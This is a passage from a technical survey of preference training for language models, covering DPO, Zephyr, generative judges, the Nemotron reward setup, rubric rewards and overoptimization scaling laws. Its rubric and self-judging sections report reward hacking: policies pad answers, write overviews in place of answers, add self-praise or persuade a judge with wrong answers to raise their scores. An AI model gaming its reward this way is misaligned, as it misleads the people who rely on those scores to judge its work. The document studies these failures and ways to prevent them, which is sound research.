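The DPO loss depends only on how much the likelihood of the chosen output changes relative to that of the rejected one. If the chosen output becomes half as likely as under the reference policy and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss falls, even though the policy now produces the chosen output less often. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that there is no theorem for how much a lower DPO loss raises the expected reward.

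DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF but isn't reinforcement learning in the strict sense. A reinforcement learning algorithm has the policy act, measures the reward for its actions, and updates the policy based on that reward. Offline DPO instead trains the policy with a classification loss on the probabilities it assigns to existing outputs. The policy generates no outputs during training and receives no reward.

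### Zephyr

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for comparisons between outputs of the reference policy, but the formula can be computed for outputs from any model, so developers of open models could apply it to public datasets such as UltraFeedback. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) did this at the AI company Hugging Face in *Zephyr*, which helped make DPO a common choice for open models.

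They first trained Mistral 7B with SFT on about 200,000 dialogues that GPT-3.5 Turbo generated. The full set contained 1.47 million, but a model trained on all of them made capitalization errors and prefaced even simple answers with remarks about having no personal experiences. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, using the answer with the highest average score as the chosen output and a random one of the other three as the rejected output. They chose a random answer rather than the worst one because it made the comparisons more varied and harder. Training typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

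The final model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model ten times larger that was trained with human feedback. On AlpacaEval, the final model scored 90.6%, slightly below Llama 2-Chat's 92.7%. To find out which steps mattered, Tunstall and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B in four simpler ways, with one epoch (one pass through the data) per step.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
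|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then SFT on UltraFeedback's top answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

DPO without SFT failed because the model did not learn the chat format and kept printing the markers that separate speakers. Training the SFT model to imitate the top answers made it worse, while DPO on comparisons that included the same answers improved its MT-Bench score. This suggests the rejected answers contained useful information. On AlpacaEval, however, the gain from one epoch of DPO was well within the margin of error.

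After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked almost all the training comparisons correctly, a sign of overfitting, but two more epochs still improved its benchmark scores. When SFT had lasted more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse.

As with Starling, GPT-4 labeled the training data and graded both benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 favors verbose answers and models trained on its outputs. Zephyr also remained weak at math and coding, and its training did not address safety. In one of the paper's examples, Zephyr wrote a scam text message on request and added a disclaimer.

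### What offline training loses

Offline DPO learns only about the outputs in its dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C, which the reference policy produces 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, and the only comparison prefers A to B. One policy could produce them 72%, 8% and 20% of the time, and another 9%, 1% and 90%. Both make A nine times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss, even if C is terrible. PPO would sample C, score it and apply the KL penalty to it.

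The comparisons also become less relevant as training proceeds. Once the policy has stopped making the mistakes in the rejected outputs, it needs feedback on the mistakes it makes now, and a fixed dataset can't provide this. The problem is worse when the outputs come from other models, because the policy may never have made those mistakes.

Online DPO generates new comparisons during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which the current policy generates several outputs for each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring outputs become the chosen and rejected outputs. The program then takes a step with the DPO loss and repeats the process with new outputs. With the four answers above, online DPO would compare answer 2 with answer 3 and ignore the other two, whereas GRPO would use all four. In online AI feedback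 (OAIF), a judge compares the outputs directly, without a reward model.

Several studies found advantages to training on fresh outputs from the policy. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) cites experiments by Tang and colleagues in which online methods such as PPO consistently outperformed offline ones such as DPO. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports Xu and colleagues' finding that DPO performs worse when the compared outputs differ from what the policy writes. Repeated rounds with new data helped, but DPO still failed to improve code generation.

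Online and offline training differ by degree, since a developer can update the comparisons after every step, every thousand steps or only between training runs. *BPO* (2024) reserves the term "on-policy" for training that always uses samples from the current policy, and calls training online even if some samples come from slightly earlier versions. Outputs from a recent version are usually still relevant, but become less useful as the policy changes.

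Generating fresh comparisons during training takes more compute than reusing existing ones. Three passes through 60,000 prompts with four outputs each require 720,000 generations and as many scores, while offline DPO on a public dataset requires none. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses a compromise, also found in the Tülu 3 recipe, in which the policy generates one batch of outputs before DPO starts and developers mix the resulting comparisons with existing ones. The mixed data includes the policy's initial mistakes but not those that appear during training.

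Online DPO also ignores how much better one output is than the other, since narrow and clear wins receive the same label. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead has a judge score fresh outputs and trains the policy to imitate them, with more weight on those that score above average. The method is close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning but uses more than the single best output. It did better than OAIF and online RLHF on MT-Bench and in comparisons by GPT-4 Turbo. The judge's scores also agreed with human preferences more often than its direct comparisons did.

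### Choosing which pairs to label

Active preference learning aims to reduce labeling costs by requesting labels only for the most informative pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) compared it with choosing pairs at random, using online DPO and the same number of labels.

Oh and colleagues' active method first picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain, measured by how improbable its sampled outputs are on average. It then selects the pairs of outputs for those prompts with the largest difference in implicit reward. They tested the method on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, using four open models with up to 7 billion parameters. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model based on DeBERTa to the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 and several versions of GPT-5.

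Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs are hard to improve on because the current policy's outputs are already relevant to what it needs to learn.

With the DeBERTa judge, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons against the SFT model, while their average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 percentage points. Training on fresh outputs therefore does not prevent a policy from exploiting a poor judge's errors. It can even make this more likely, because the judge rewards each new exploit as soon as it appears.

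Active selection helped in one unstable case. On the harmlessness task with Gemma-2B and the DeBERTa judge, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by 12.4 points on average, and results varied widely between runs because some collapsed. Active selection lowered it by only 0.4 points. The difference between the two methods was much smaller for the stronger starting models. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method and no large models, so other ways of choosing pairs may still be worthwhile.

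### What each method requires

Memory use depends mainly on how many models are being trained. With the widely used Adam optimizer, a model in training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimizer data, while a model that only generates or scores text takes about 2. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 112 GB and 14 GB. The estimates below use this size for every model and exclude the working memory needed to process text. Training only a small set of added weights, as Oh and colleagues did, takes much less memory.

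| Method | Separate reward model | Fresh samples from the policy | Judge calls | Approximate memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Yes | Several per prompt, before each round | Before training, to label the reward model's data | 112 GB, with scoring done beforehand |
| PPO | Yes | One or more per prompt at every step | Before training, to label the reward model's data | 252 GB |
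| GRPO | Yes | A group per prompt at every step | Before training, to label the reward model's data | 140 GB |
| Offline DPO | No | None | Before training, or none with a public dataset | 126 GB |
| Online DPO with a reward model | Yes | Two or more per prompt at every step | Before training, to label the reward model's data | 140 GB |
| Online DPO with a judge | No | Two or more per prompt at every step | At every step | 126 GB, plus the judge |

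## Using a judging language model as the reward

PPO and GRPO need a numerical reward for every output. A scalar reward model produces one directly, but a generative reward model writes a verdict, often after a paragraph of reasoning. Developers who want to train on these verdicts have to convert them into numbers, and how they do so greatly affects the trained policy.

### From a verdict to a number

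The simplest way to use a judge as the reward is to ask it for a score, as Lee and colleagues did in their variant without a reward model. Two outputs can receive the same score, and Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, found such ties in 8.2% of benchmark comparisons. Averaging two independent judgments of each output reduced the tie rate to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47%.

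Another way is to show the judge the new output beside a reference output and use the probability it assigns to the verdict that favors the new one. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, connect this probability, p, to the Bradley–Terry model:

r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) = log(p / (1 − p)).

If the judge gives the new output a 73% chance of being better, its reward is about 1 higher than the reference output's. At 95% the difference is 2.9, and at 50% it is zero.

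Using the probability of the judge's verdict as the reward works poorly when the judge reasons first. Once the judge has written that answer A is more accurate and complete, the verdict "A" is almost certain, whether A is slightly better or far better. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this collapse and notes that the probability also reflects the judge's confidence, which need not match people's preferences. Leaving out the reasoning makes the probabilities more varied but gives up a main advantage of using a language model as the judge.

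A judge can also compare the outputs in a group with each other, and each output's reward is the number of comparisons it wins. The reward uses only the verdicts, so the judge's certainty doesn't affect it. The drawback is that comparing every pair of n outputs takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments, or 120 for 16 outputs.

### Training a judge

Any capable language model can judge when prompted, but training on labeled comparisons makes it a better judge. Mahan and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested it on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons. It matched 52% of the labels without reasoning, barely better than chance, and 68% with reasoning.

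Mahan and colleagues then had the model write reasoning for the training comparisons, kept the reasoning that ended in the right verdict, and trained the model to imitate it. Accuracy stayed at 67%. It rose to 73.9% when they also used the failures, running DPO with successful reasoning as the chosen output and unsuccessful reasoning as the rejected one. A scalar reward model trained on the same comparisons did about as well. The generative judge needed a majority vote over 32 judgments to reach 73.9%, so on comparisons like those in training it used much more computation with no advantage. They report that the generative judge generalized better to RewardBench, whose comparisons come from other sources.

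Later recipes for training a judge usually start with imitation and continue with reinforcement learning. A stronger model writes reasoning for comparisons with known labels, and the new judge learns to imitate that reasoning. The judge then writes several verdicts for each comparison and receives a reward of 1 for each verdict that matches the label and 0 otherwise. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes RM-R1, an open judge from 2025, as an example of this two-stage training.

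Suppose the judge gets six of eight verdicts on a comparison right. With GRPO, the reasoning behind each correct verdict has an advantage of 0.58, and the reasoning behind each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the comparison provides no training signal. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, therefore kept only comparisons that their judge got right two to six times out of eight after imitation. They used 20,000 examples for imitation, with evaluations by a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, and 5,000 for reinforcement learning.

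Training a judge to score one output at a time is harder, because a comparison doesn't provide the correct score for either output. Song and colleagues have the judge score the chosen and rejected outputs four times each. A score for the chosen output earns +1 if it is above the rejected output's average, and −1 otherwise. A score for the rejected output earns +1 if it is below the chosen output's average, and −1 otherwise. If the chosen output gets 8, 7, 6 and 5 and the rejected one gets 6, 5, 5 and 4, the averages are 6.5 and 5, so only the chosen output's 5 earns −1. A version that rewarded larger gaps made training collapse, because the judge kept pushing its scores toward the extremes.

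### The judge behind Nemotron 3 Nano

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one of the most fully documented examples, which NVIDIA released in December 2025. The policy has 31.6 billion parameters and uses about 3.2 billion of them for each token. The judge has 235 billion parameters. NVIDIA made it by training Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an open reasoning model, further with GRPO.

The judge reads a conversation, the user's latest request and two candidate answers. It reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives a ranking from 1, meaning that the first answer is far better, to 6, meaning that the second is. In training, its reward is

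−10 · (1 if the format is wrong, otherwise 0) − error in the first score − error in the second score − error in the ranking.

If the labels are 4, 2 and a ranking of 2, and the judge writes 4, 3 and a ranking of 3, the reward is −2. This penalizes small errors less than large ones, whereas a right-or-wrong reward penalizes all errors equally.

The judge's training data came from HelpSteer3, a set of human votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, and synthetic safety comparisons. NVIDIA included each comparison in both orders to counter position bias. HelpSteer3 and the LMArena votes record people's preferences, so the judge learned partly from human comparisons. Its feedback then trains the policy in a stage NVIDIA calls RLHF. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, a model produced the harmlessness labels by applying written principles.

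At each step of training the policy, NVIDIA sampled 16 answers to each of 128 prompts. It arranged the answers to each prompt in a ring and compared each answer with the next, which takes 16 judgments per prompt instead of the 120 needed to compare all pairs. Each answer appears once in first position and once in second, and its base reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores.

If two answers receive the same helpfulness score, the ranking breaks the tie. This adjustment adds 3.5 minus the ranking to the first answer's score and subtracts the same amount from the second's. Suppose answer A and its neighbor both get 4, with a ranking of 3, which slightly favors A. Their scores become 4.5 and 3.5. If A gets 4 in its other comparison, its base reward is the average of its two scores, 4.25.

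The ring makes training practical, but it compares each answer with only two of the other 15. If the judge scores an average answer more harshly beside an excellent one, part of the reward depends on which two answers happened to be next to it in the ring.

### Adjusting the reward for length

With the base reward alone, outputs quickly grew longer during training. Most of the added length was in the policy's reasoning, which the judge did not receive, so NVIDIA distinguishes this growth from the familiar problem of judges favoring long answers. The policy learned to reason longer because doing so raised its scores, even on chat prompts that needed little reasoning.

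NVIDIA's first adjustment compares the length of the reasoning within each group of 16 responses. Weights fall linearly from 1 for the shortest reasoning to 0 for the longest. The training program subtracts the group's average weight from each weight, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the reward. If reasoning ranges from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and averages 2,600, the average weight is 0.6, so the shortest gains 0.2 and the longest loses 0.3. The program makes the same adjustment for the length of the final answer.

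Because the adjustment is relative, it does not penalize a difficult prompt as a whole for needing long reasoning. The output with the shortest reasoning gets a further bonus of 0.5, and the one with the shortest answer gets another 0.5, but only if the output's base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile. This condition keeps the policy from earning the bonus with short, poor answers. Verbosity fell by 30% during training, with no loss of accuracy.

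### What Nemotron-Cascade 2 changed

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) used the same pretrained model, preference data and kind of judge, but compared all 120 pairs of the 16 answers to each prompt. With 128 prompts per step, that makes 15,360 comparisons per step, up from 2,048 with the ring. Preference training lasted only about 30 steps, which still adds up to about 460,000 comparisons by a 235-billion-parameter judge.

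They kept the length adjustments and added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.03 to protect what the policy had learned in earlier stages. They also trained only on outputs with reasoning. Including outputs without reasoning slightly improved chat results but damaged instruction following too much for later training to repair.

On ArenaHard v2, a chat benchmark in which a language model grades the answers, Nemotron-Cascade 2 averaged 83.5, compared with 67.7 for Nemotron 3 Nano. The two models also differ in their SFT data and in the order and content of their training stages, so it is unclear how much of the difference in scores came from comparing all pairs.

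The Nemotron-Cascade 2 team ran a more controlled test of preference training against on-policy distillation, in which the policy writes an answer and is trained on the difference between a teacher model's log probability and its own for each token. From the same starting point, 160 steps of preference training with the judge raised the ArenaHard score from 71.5 to 80.7 on hard prompts and from 40.6 to 71.2 on creative writing. Distillation reached 85.5 and 71.0 in 52 steps. But one of the teachers was a checkpoint the team had already trained with the judge. The result therefore shows that distillation is a faster way to transfer the gains from training with the judge, but the judge was still needed to train that teacher.

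### Accuracy by model size

NVIDIA chose a generative judge partly because earlier studies had found that such judges generalize better than scalar reward models. This advantage seems to depend on model size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) tested many judges on seven sets of preference comparisons.

| Type | 7–8 billion parameters | 32 billion | 70 billion |
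|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 65.7–68.7% | Not tested | 71.8% |
| Earlier generative models (RM-R1 and RRM) | 57.6–59.0% | 70.1–70.4% | Not tested |
| Their generative model (RM-NLHF) | 63.4% | 73.0% | Not tested |

The 63.4% is the average of the model's seven scores, but the paper reports 64.8%. Scalar models were clearly better at the small size, while a 32-billion-parameter generative model beat a scalar model twice as large. The authors conclude that generative judges gain more from size. The comparison only loosely supports this because the scalar models started from Llama and the generative ones from Qwen, their training data differed, and there was only one large scalar model.

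In a cleaner test, Song and colleagues trained a scalar model and a generative judge from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 21,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons. Across two benchmarks, the scalar model averaged 71.6%, the generative judge averaged 77.7% when comparing pairs, and a version of the judge that scored outputs one at a time averaged 77.1%. Writing out the reasoning therefore improved accuracy at this model size.

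The version that scores outputs one at a time is also much faster than one that compares pairs. Song and colleagues found that it took 210 seconds per step of policy training, compared with 560 for RM-R1. Training the judge took 22 hours longer, but policy training took 61 hours less. A scalar model was faster than either.

### Rewards from rankings

More accurate verdicts don't necessarily produce a better policy. In the RRC experiments, Wang and colleagues trained scalar and generative reward models on HelpSteer3 and used each to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO. Only the generative models also learned from HelpSteer3's written explanations. The generative models ranked answers much more accurately than the scalar ones, but most of this advantage disappeared when the verdict's probability served as the reward.

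Counting how many of the judge's comparisons each output wins recovered it. In one version, the judge compares the outputs in a group with each other. In another, it compares each output with a fixed set of "anchor" outputs from the reference policy. The results below are for 8-billion-parameter reward models.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard v2 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 55.4 |
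| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 52.7 |
| Probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 51.4 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 55.1 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 55.4 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 11.2 | 56.9 |

Replacing a scalar score with the probability of a text verdict added 2.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, and replacing that probability with wins against anchors added another 3.6. Rewards from rankings also avoided most of the loss on MMLU-Redux, a knowledge test that doesn't use a judge.

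The share of anchors that an output y beats is an estimate of F(y), the share of reference outputs that are worse than y. Best-of-N depends on the same quantity, so the anchor method amounts to training on ranks assigned by a language model. Wang and colleagues argue that the number of wins reflects how much better one output is than another, but a narrow win counts as much as a clear one.

Comparing n outputs with anchors takes fewer comparisons than comparing all pairs only when there are fewer than (n − 1)/2 anchors. With 16 outputs and 8 anchors, the judge makes 128 comparisons, slightly more than the 120 needed for all pairs. Taking eight votes per comparison multiplies the number of judgments by eight.

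### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge choosing between two answers can often guess correctly. The January 2026 study of judges by size found that the judge's critique was wrong or missed the main flaw in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those of a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. In one example, the judge correctly preferred one of two answers about the French Revolution, but it did so because that answer was better organized, and it called both factually correct. The human critique had faulted the rejected answer for inaccuracies.

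These percentages come from a language model that compared the critiques with human ones. This method was correct for about 92% of the critiques in a small test of 49, so the exact figures are uncertain. However, the problem is too common to be only measurement error.

Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone can make this worse. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues trained judges that list criteria, decide which answer is better on each, and then give an overall verdict. They compared the results with human feedback in HelpSteer3.

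| Training | Correct verdicts | Agreement with human criteria | Correct decisions on matching criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning on the verdict | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning on the verdict and the steps | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

Rewarding the judge only for its verdicts made them more accurate but made the evaluations behind them less accurate. The judge learned to pick a winner first and then decide the individual criteria in the winner's favor. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues added a second model that sees one criterion at a time and never sees the overall verdict. The judge gets an extra reward for each criterion on which the two models agree. The training also teaches the judge to write criteria closer to those in high-quality reference lists.

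Better evaluations seem to produce better policies. The January study trained one judge with a reward for matching human critiques and another without it, then used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with the first judge won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four grading models, while writing shorter answers. Wang and colleagues had human critiques for only part of their data, so they trained another model to predict the reward for the rest. They had to keep updating this model because it became less accurate as the judge's writing changed.

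Scalar models remain competitive, however. Chen and colleagues used several reward models to label comparisons for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The policy's average over three chat scores rose from 40.3 to 48.8 with their 8-billion-parameter judge, to 47.1 with a Skywork scalar model, and to 46.9 with their 4-billion-parameter judge. The extra supervision therefore did not give the smaller judge an advantage over the scalar model.

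### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric or checklist separates the considerations that a single verdict combines. If the prompt is to recommend three novels to a ten-year-old in under 100 words, the checklist might require that the answer name exactly three novels, stay under the word limit and suit the child's age. A judge, or sometimes a simple program, checks each item. The reward is usually a weighted sum. If age counts double and the answer fails only on length, it gets 3 of 4 points, or 0.75.

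*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) generates a separate checklist for every instruction. Each item should cover one aspect of quality and be objective enough to check. A language model can write the list from the instruction alone, or after seeing several candidate answers. Lists written from the instruction alone read more naturally, but lists written after seeing candidates had more objective, better separated items and were better overall.

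Whether the claim in the title of Chen and colleagues' paper holds depends on which reward model is used for comparison. DPO with checklist feedback averaged 42.6, slightly above the scalar model ArmoRM at 42.2 and well below the Skywork model at 47.1.

A policy can also exploit gaps in a checklist. In early experiments with checklist rewards, models sometimes wrote an overview of the requested response instead of the response itself. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of behavior linguistic reward hacking, where an output satisfies the wording of a criterion but not its purpose. A common form is padding an answer to satisfy a criterion about completeness.

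The weighted sum adds to the problem, because points on other criteria can offset a serious error. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) cites a finding by Mahmoud and colleagues that judges with a rubric preferred the model after reinforcement learning, while judges without one preferred the model before it. The gains were concentrated in criteria about whether something is present, and the rubrics omitted important ways an answer can fail.

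Several methods from 2026 try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that rubric rewards first improved and then worsened results on unfamiliar tasks, so it removes criteria at random during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's mistakes to revise and reweight the criteria during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead plants known biases in a judge to detect when a policy starts to exploit them.

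### When the policy judges itself

In a self-rewarding model, the policy and the judge are the same language model. This removes the need for a stronger judge, but it assumes that recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one. The judge may also share the policy's mistakes and give them high scores.

Liang and colleagues train a judge without human labels. For each comparison, the judge gives eight verdicts, counted as −1 for the first answer and +1 for the second. The method adds their average to the average of the labels it assigned in earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. The judge receives a positive reward for verdicts that match this label. For example, if five of the eight verdicts favor the first answer, their average is −0.25. If the earlier labels average 0.5, the sum is 0.25, so the new label still favors the second answer.

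This method raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% after reinforcement learning on labeled data. Liang and colleagues show that consistency can be a useful signal when a judge is already right more than half the time, but it can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

Training a policy with itself as the judge is riskier. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge on grade-school math problems, without showing the judge the correct answers. In three of five runs, the share of answers the judge approved rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, while the share of correct answers did not change significantly. The judge accepted 54% of wrong answers before training and 75–82% afterwards. A different judge, Qwen3-4B, also accepted many more of the wrong answers in the runs it checked, so the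 policy had learned to write answers that were persuasive in general.

Training on a judging model's scores can also fail in stranger ways. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models trained directly on their own rubric judgments inserted stray non-English tokens into stories. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a software environment will respond to an agent. This model could raise its score from a separate judge by adding praise for its own prediction, so its developers based part of the reward on fixed rules that praise cannot influence.

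In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations initially improved at reasoning. With much longer training, its accuracy dropped sharply while its reward kept rising, and its reasoning became formulaic and detached from the problem. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for just 1% of the prompts prevented this collapse.

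## Why a reward model that ranks well can train badly

A reward model that picks good answers from a policy's ordinary samples may still be a poor reward for training. Training usually depends on the size of the reward model's scores as well as their order, and on how it scores outputs that the policy rarely produced before.

### Overoptimization measured with a gold reward model

Measuring precisely how quality rises and then falls under optimization would take a very large number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human raters. This "gold" reward model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter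 policy against each proxy, with best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

Their curves use the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, d = √KL. The gain in gold score is

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d).

α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β (which is not the KL penalty) describes how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, and the second can't be accurate very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-N formula, which they chose using data up to N = 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

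The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-N the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / (2β), with a gain of α² / (4β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β · log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β · exp(α/β − 1).

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-N, quality peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats or about 150 samples, and the gain falls to zero at 16 nats. If α is 1 and β is 0.5 for reinforcement learning, quality peaks at 7.4 nats and the gain falls to zero at about 55 nats.

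In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-N for the same improvement. Best-of-N stays close to what the policy already writes, while each PPO update starts from the policy the previous update produced. A developer therefore can't use the KL divergence at which best-of-N peaked to decide when to stop PPO. The two methods looked more alike in plots of the gold score against the proxy score, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

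Larger proxy reward models led to higher peak gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times in training did not. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

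Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in the proxy reward model. The first is random noise. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, only half of any increase in the proxy score is real, but quality still rises. The second appears when outputs move outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well after extra length has stopped helping. They attribute most of the fall in quality to this second kind, which a test on ordinary samples can easily miss.

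The gold reward model is only a substitute for people. The experiment measures how far the proxies depart from the gold model, but not whether the gold model itself matches human judgment.

### Overoptimization in DPO

DPO shows the same rise and fall, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

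As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates first rose and then fell. With a weak KL penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. Of the three methods, IPO was the most resistant to overoptimization. Correcting for length changed the results but did not prevent overoptimization.

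Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the curve's exact shape.

A DPO policy is also an implicit reward model, so Rafailov and colleagues could check how accurately each policy ranked held-out pairs. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had no visible relation to the quality of the policies' summaries.

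### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons improved the gold score, but they had no simple formula for how much. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}.

Their theory treats a prompt's possible answers as a large pool of outputs whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of all outputs is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that no policy can gain more than

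σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has two parts, and the first bounds the gain that the KL budget allows. The reference policy's choices don't depend on the rewards, so on average it gets the mean reward. By a standard inequality, a shift of K nats can raise that average by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

A dataset of M comparisons includes at most 2M different outputs, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. It contains no information about any other output, so the policy can expect only an average reward from choosing one of those. At best, the policy can find the highest of about 2pM random draws. The expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ grows only as σ√(2 log n), so each further improvement requires many more draws.

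Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to this limit. With M comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among about √(2M) outputs and so rank them all. Choosing the highest-ranked relevant output then comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when both the budget and the dataset are large.

If data is the limit, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons multiplies the gain by

√(log 100,000 / log 10,000) = √1.25 = 1.12.

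Ten times the data therefore raises the bound by about 12% if we ignore the factor 2p. With that factor included, the increase is about 20% when only 1% of outputs are relevant to a given prompt. If the KL budget is the limit, more data adds nothing until the developer raises that budget. Ten times the data raises log M by 2.3, which justifies a KL budget roughly 2.3 nats larger, or about ten times as many samples in best-of-N.

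Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

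The evidence for slow growth is strong, but the evidence that it follows √(log M) is weaker. For the same proxy, a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, which is not significantly different from the √(log M) result. For the two larger proxies trained on noise-free labels, √(log M) fit significantly better. The experiments added data only by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so they do not show the effect of more comparisons per prompt.

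Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and a reweighting of the same 8,192 answers that approximates the ideal result of RLHF. They did not train any policies, so the law describes how much a dataset can contribute but has not yet been tested on a policy that learns to write answers the reward model has never seen.

### Better reward models, similar policies

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared selection and training directly. They built four reward models from Tülu 2, an open model family, by training two sizes of model on either UltraFeedback alone or a larger mix that included it. They used each reward model to choose among 16 answers from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model, and also to train that model with PPO.

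| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 |

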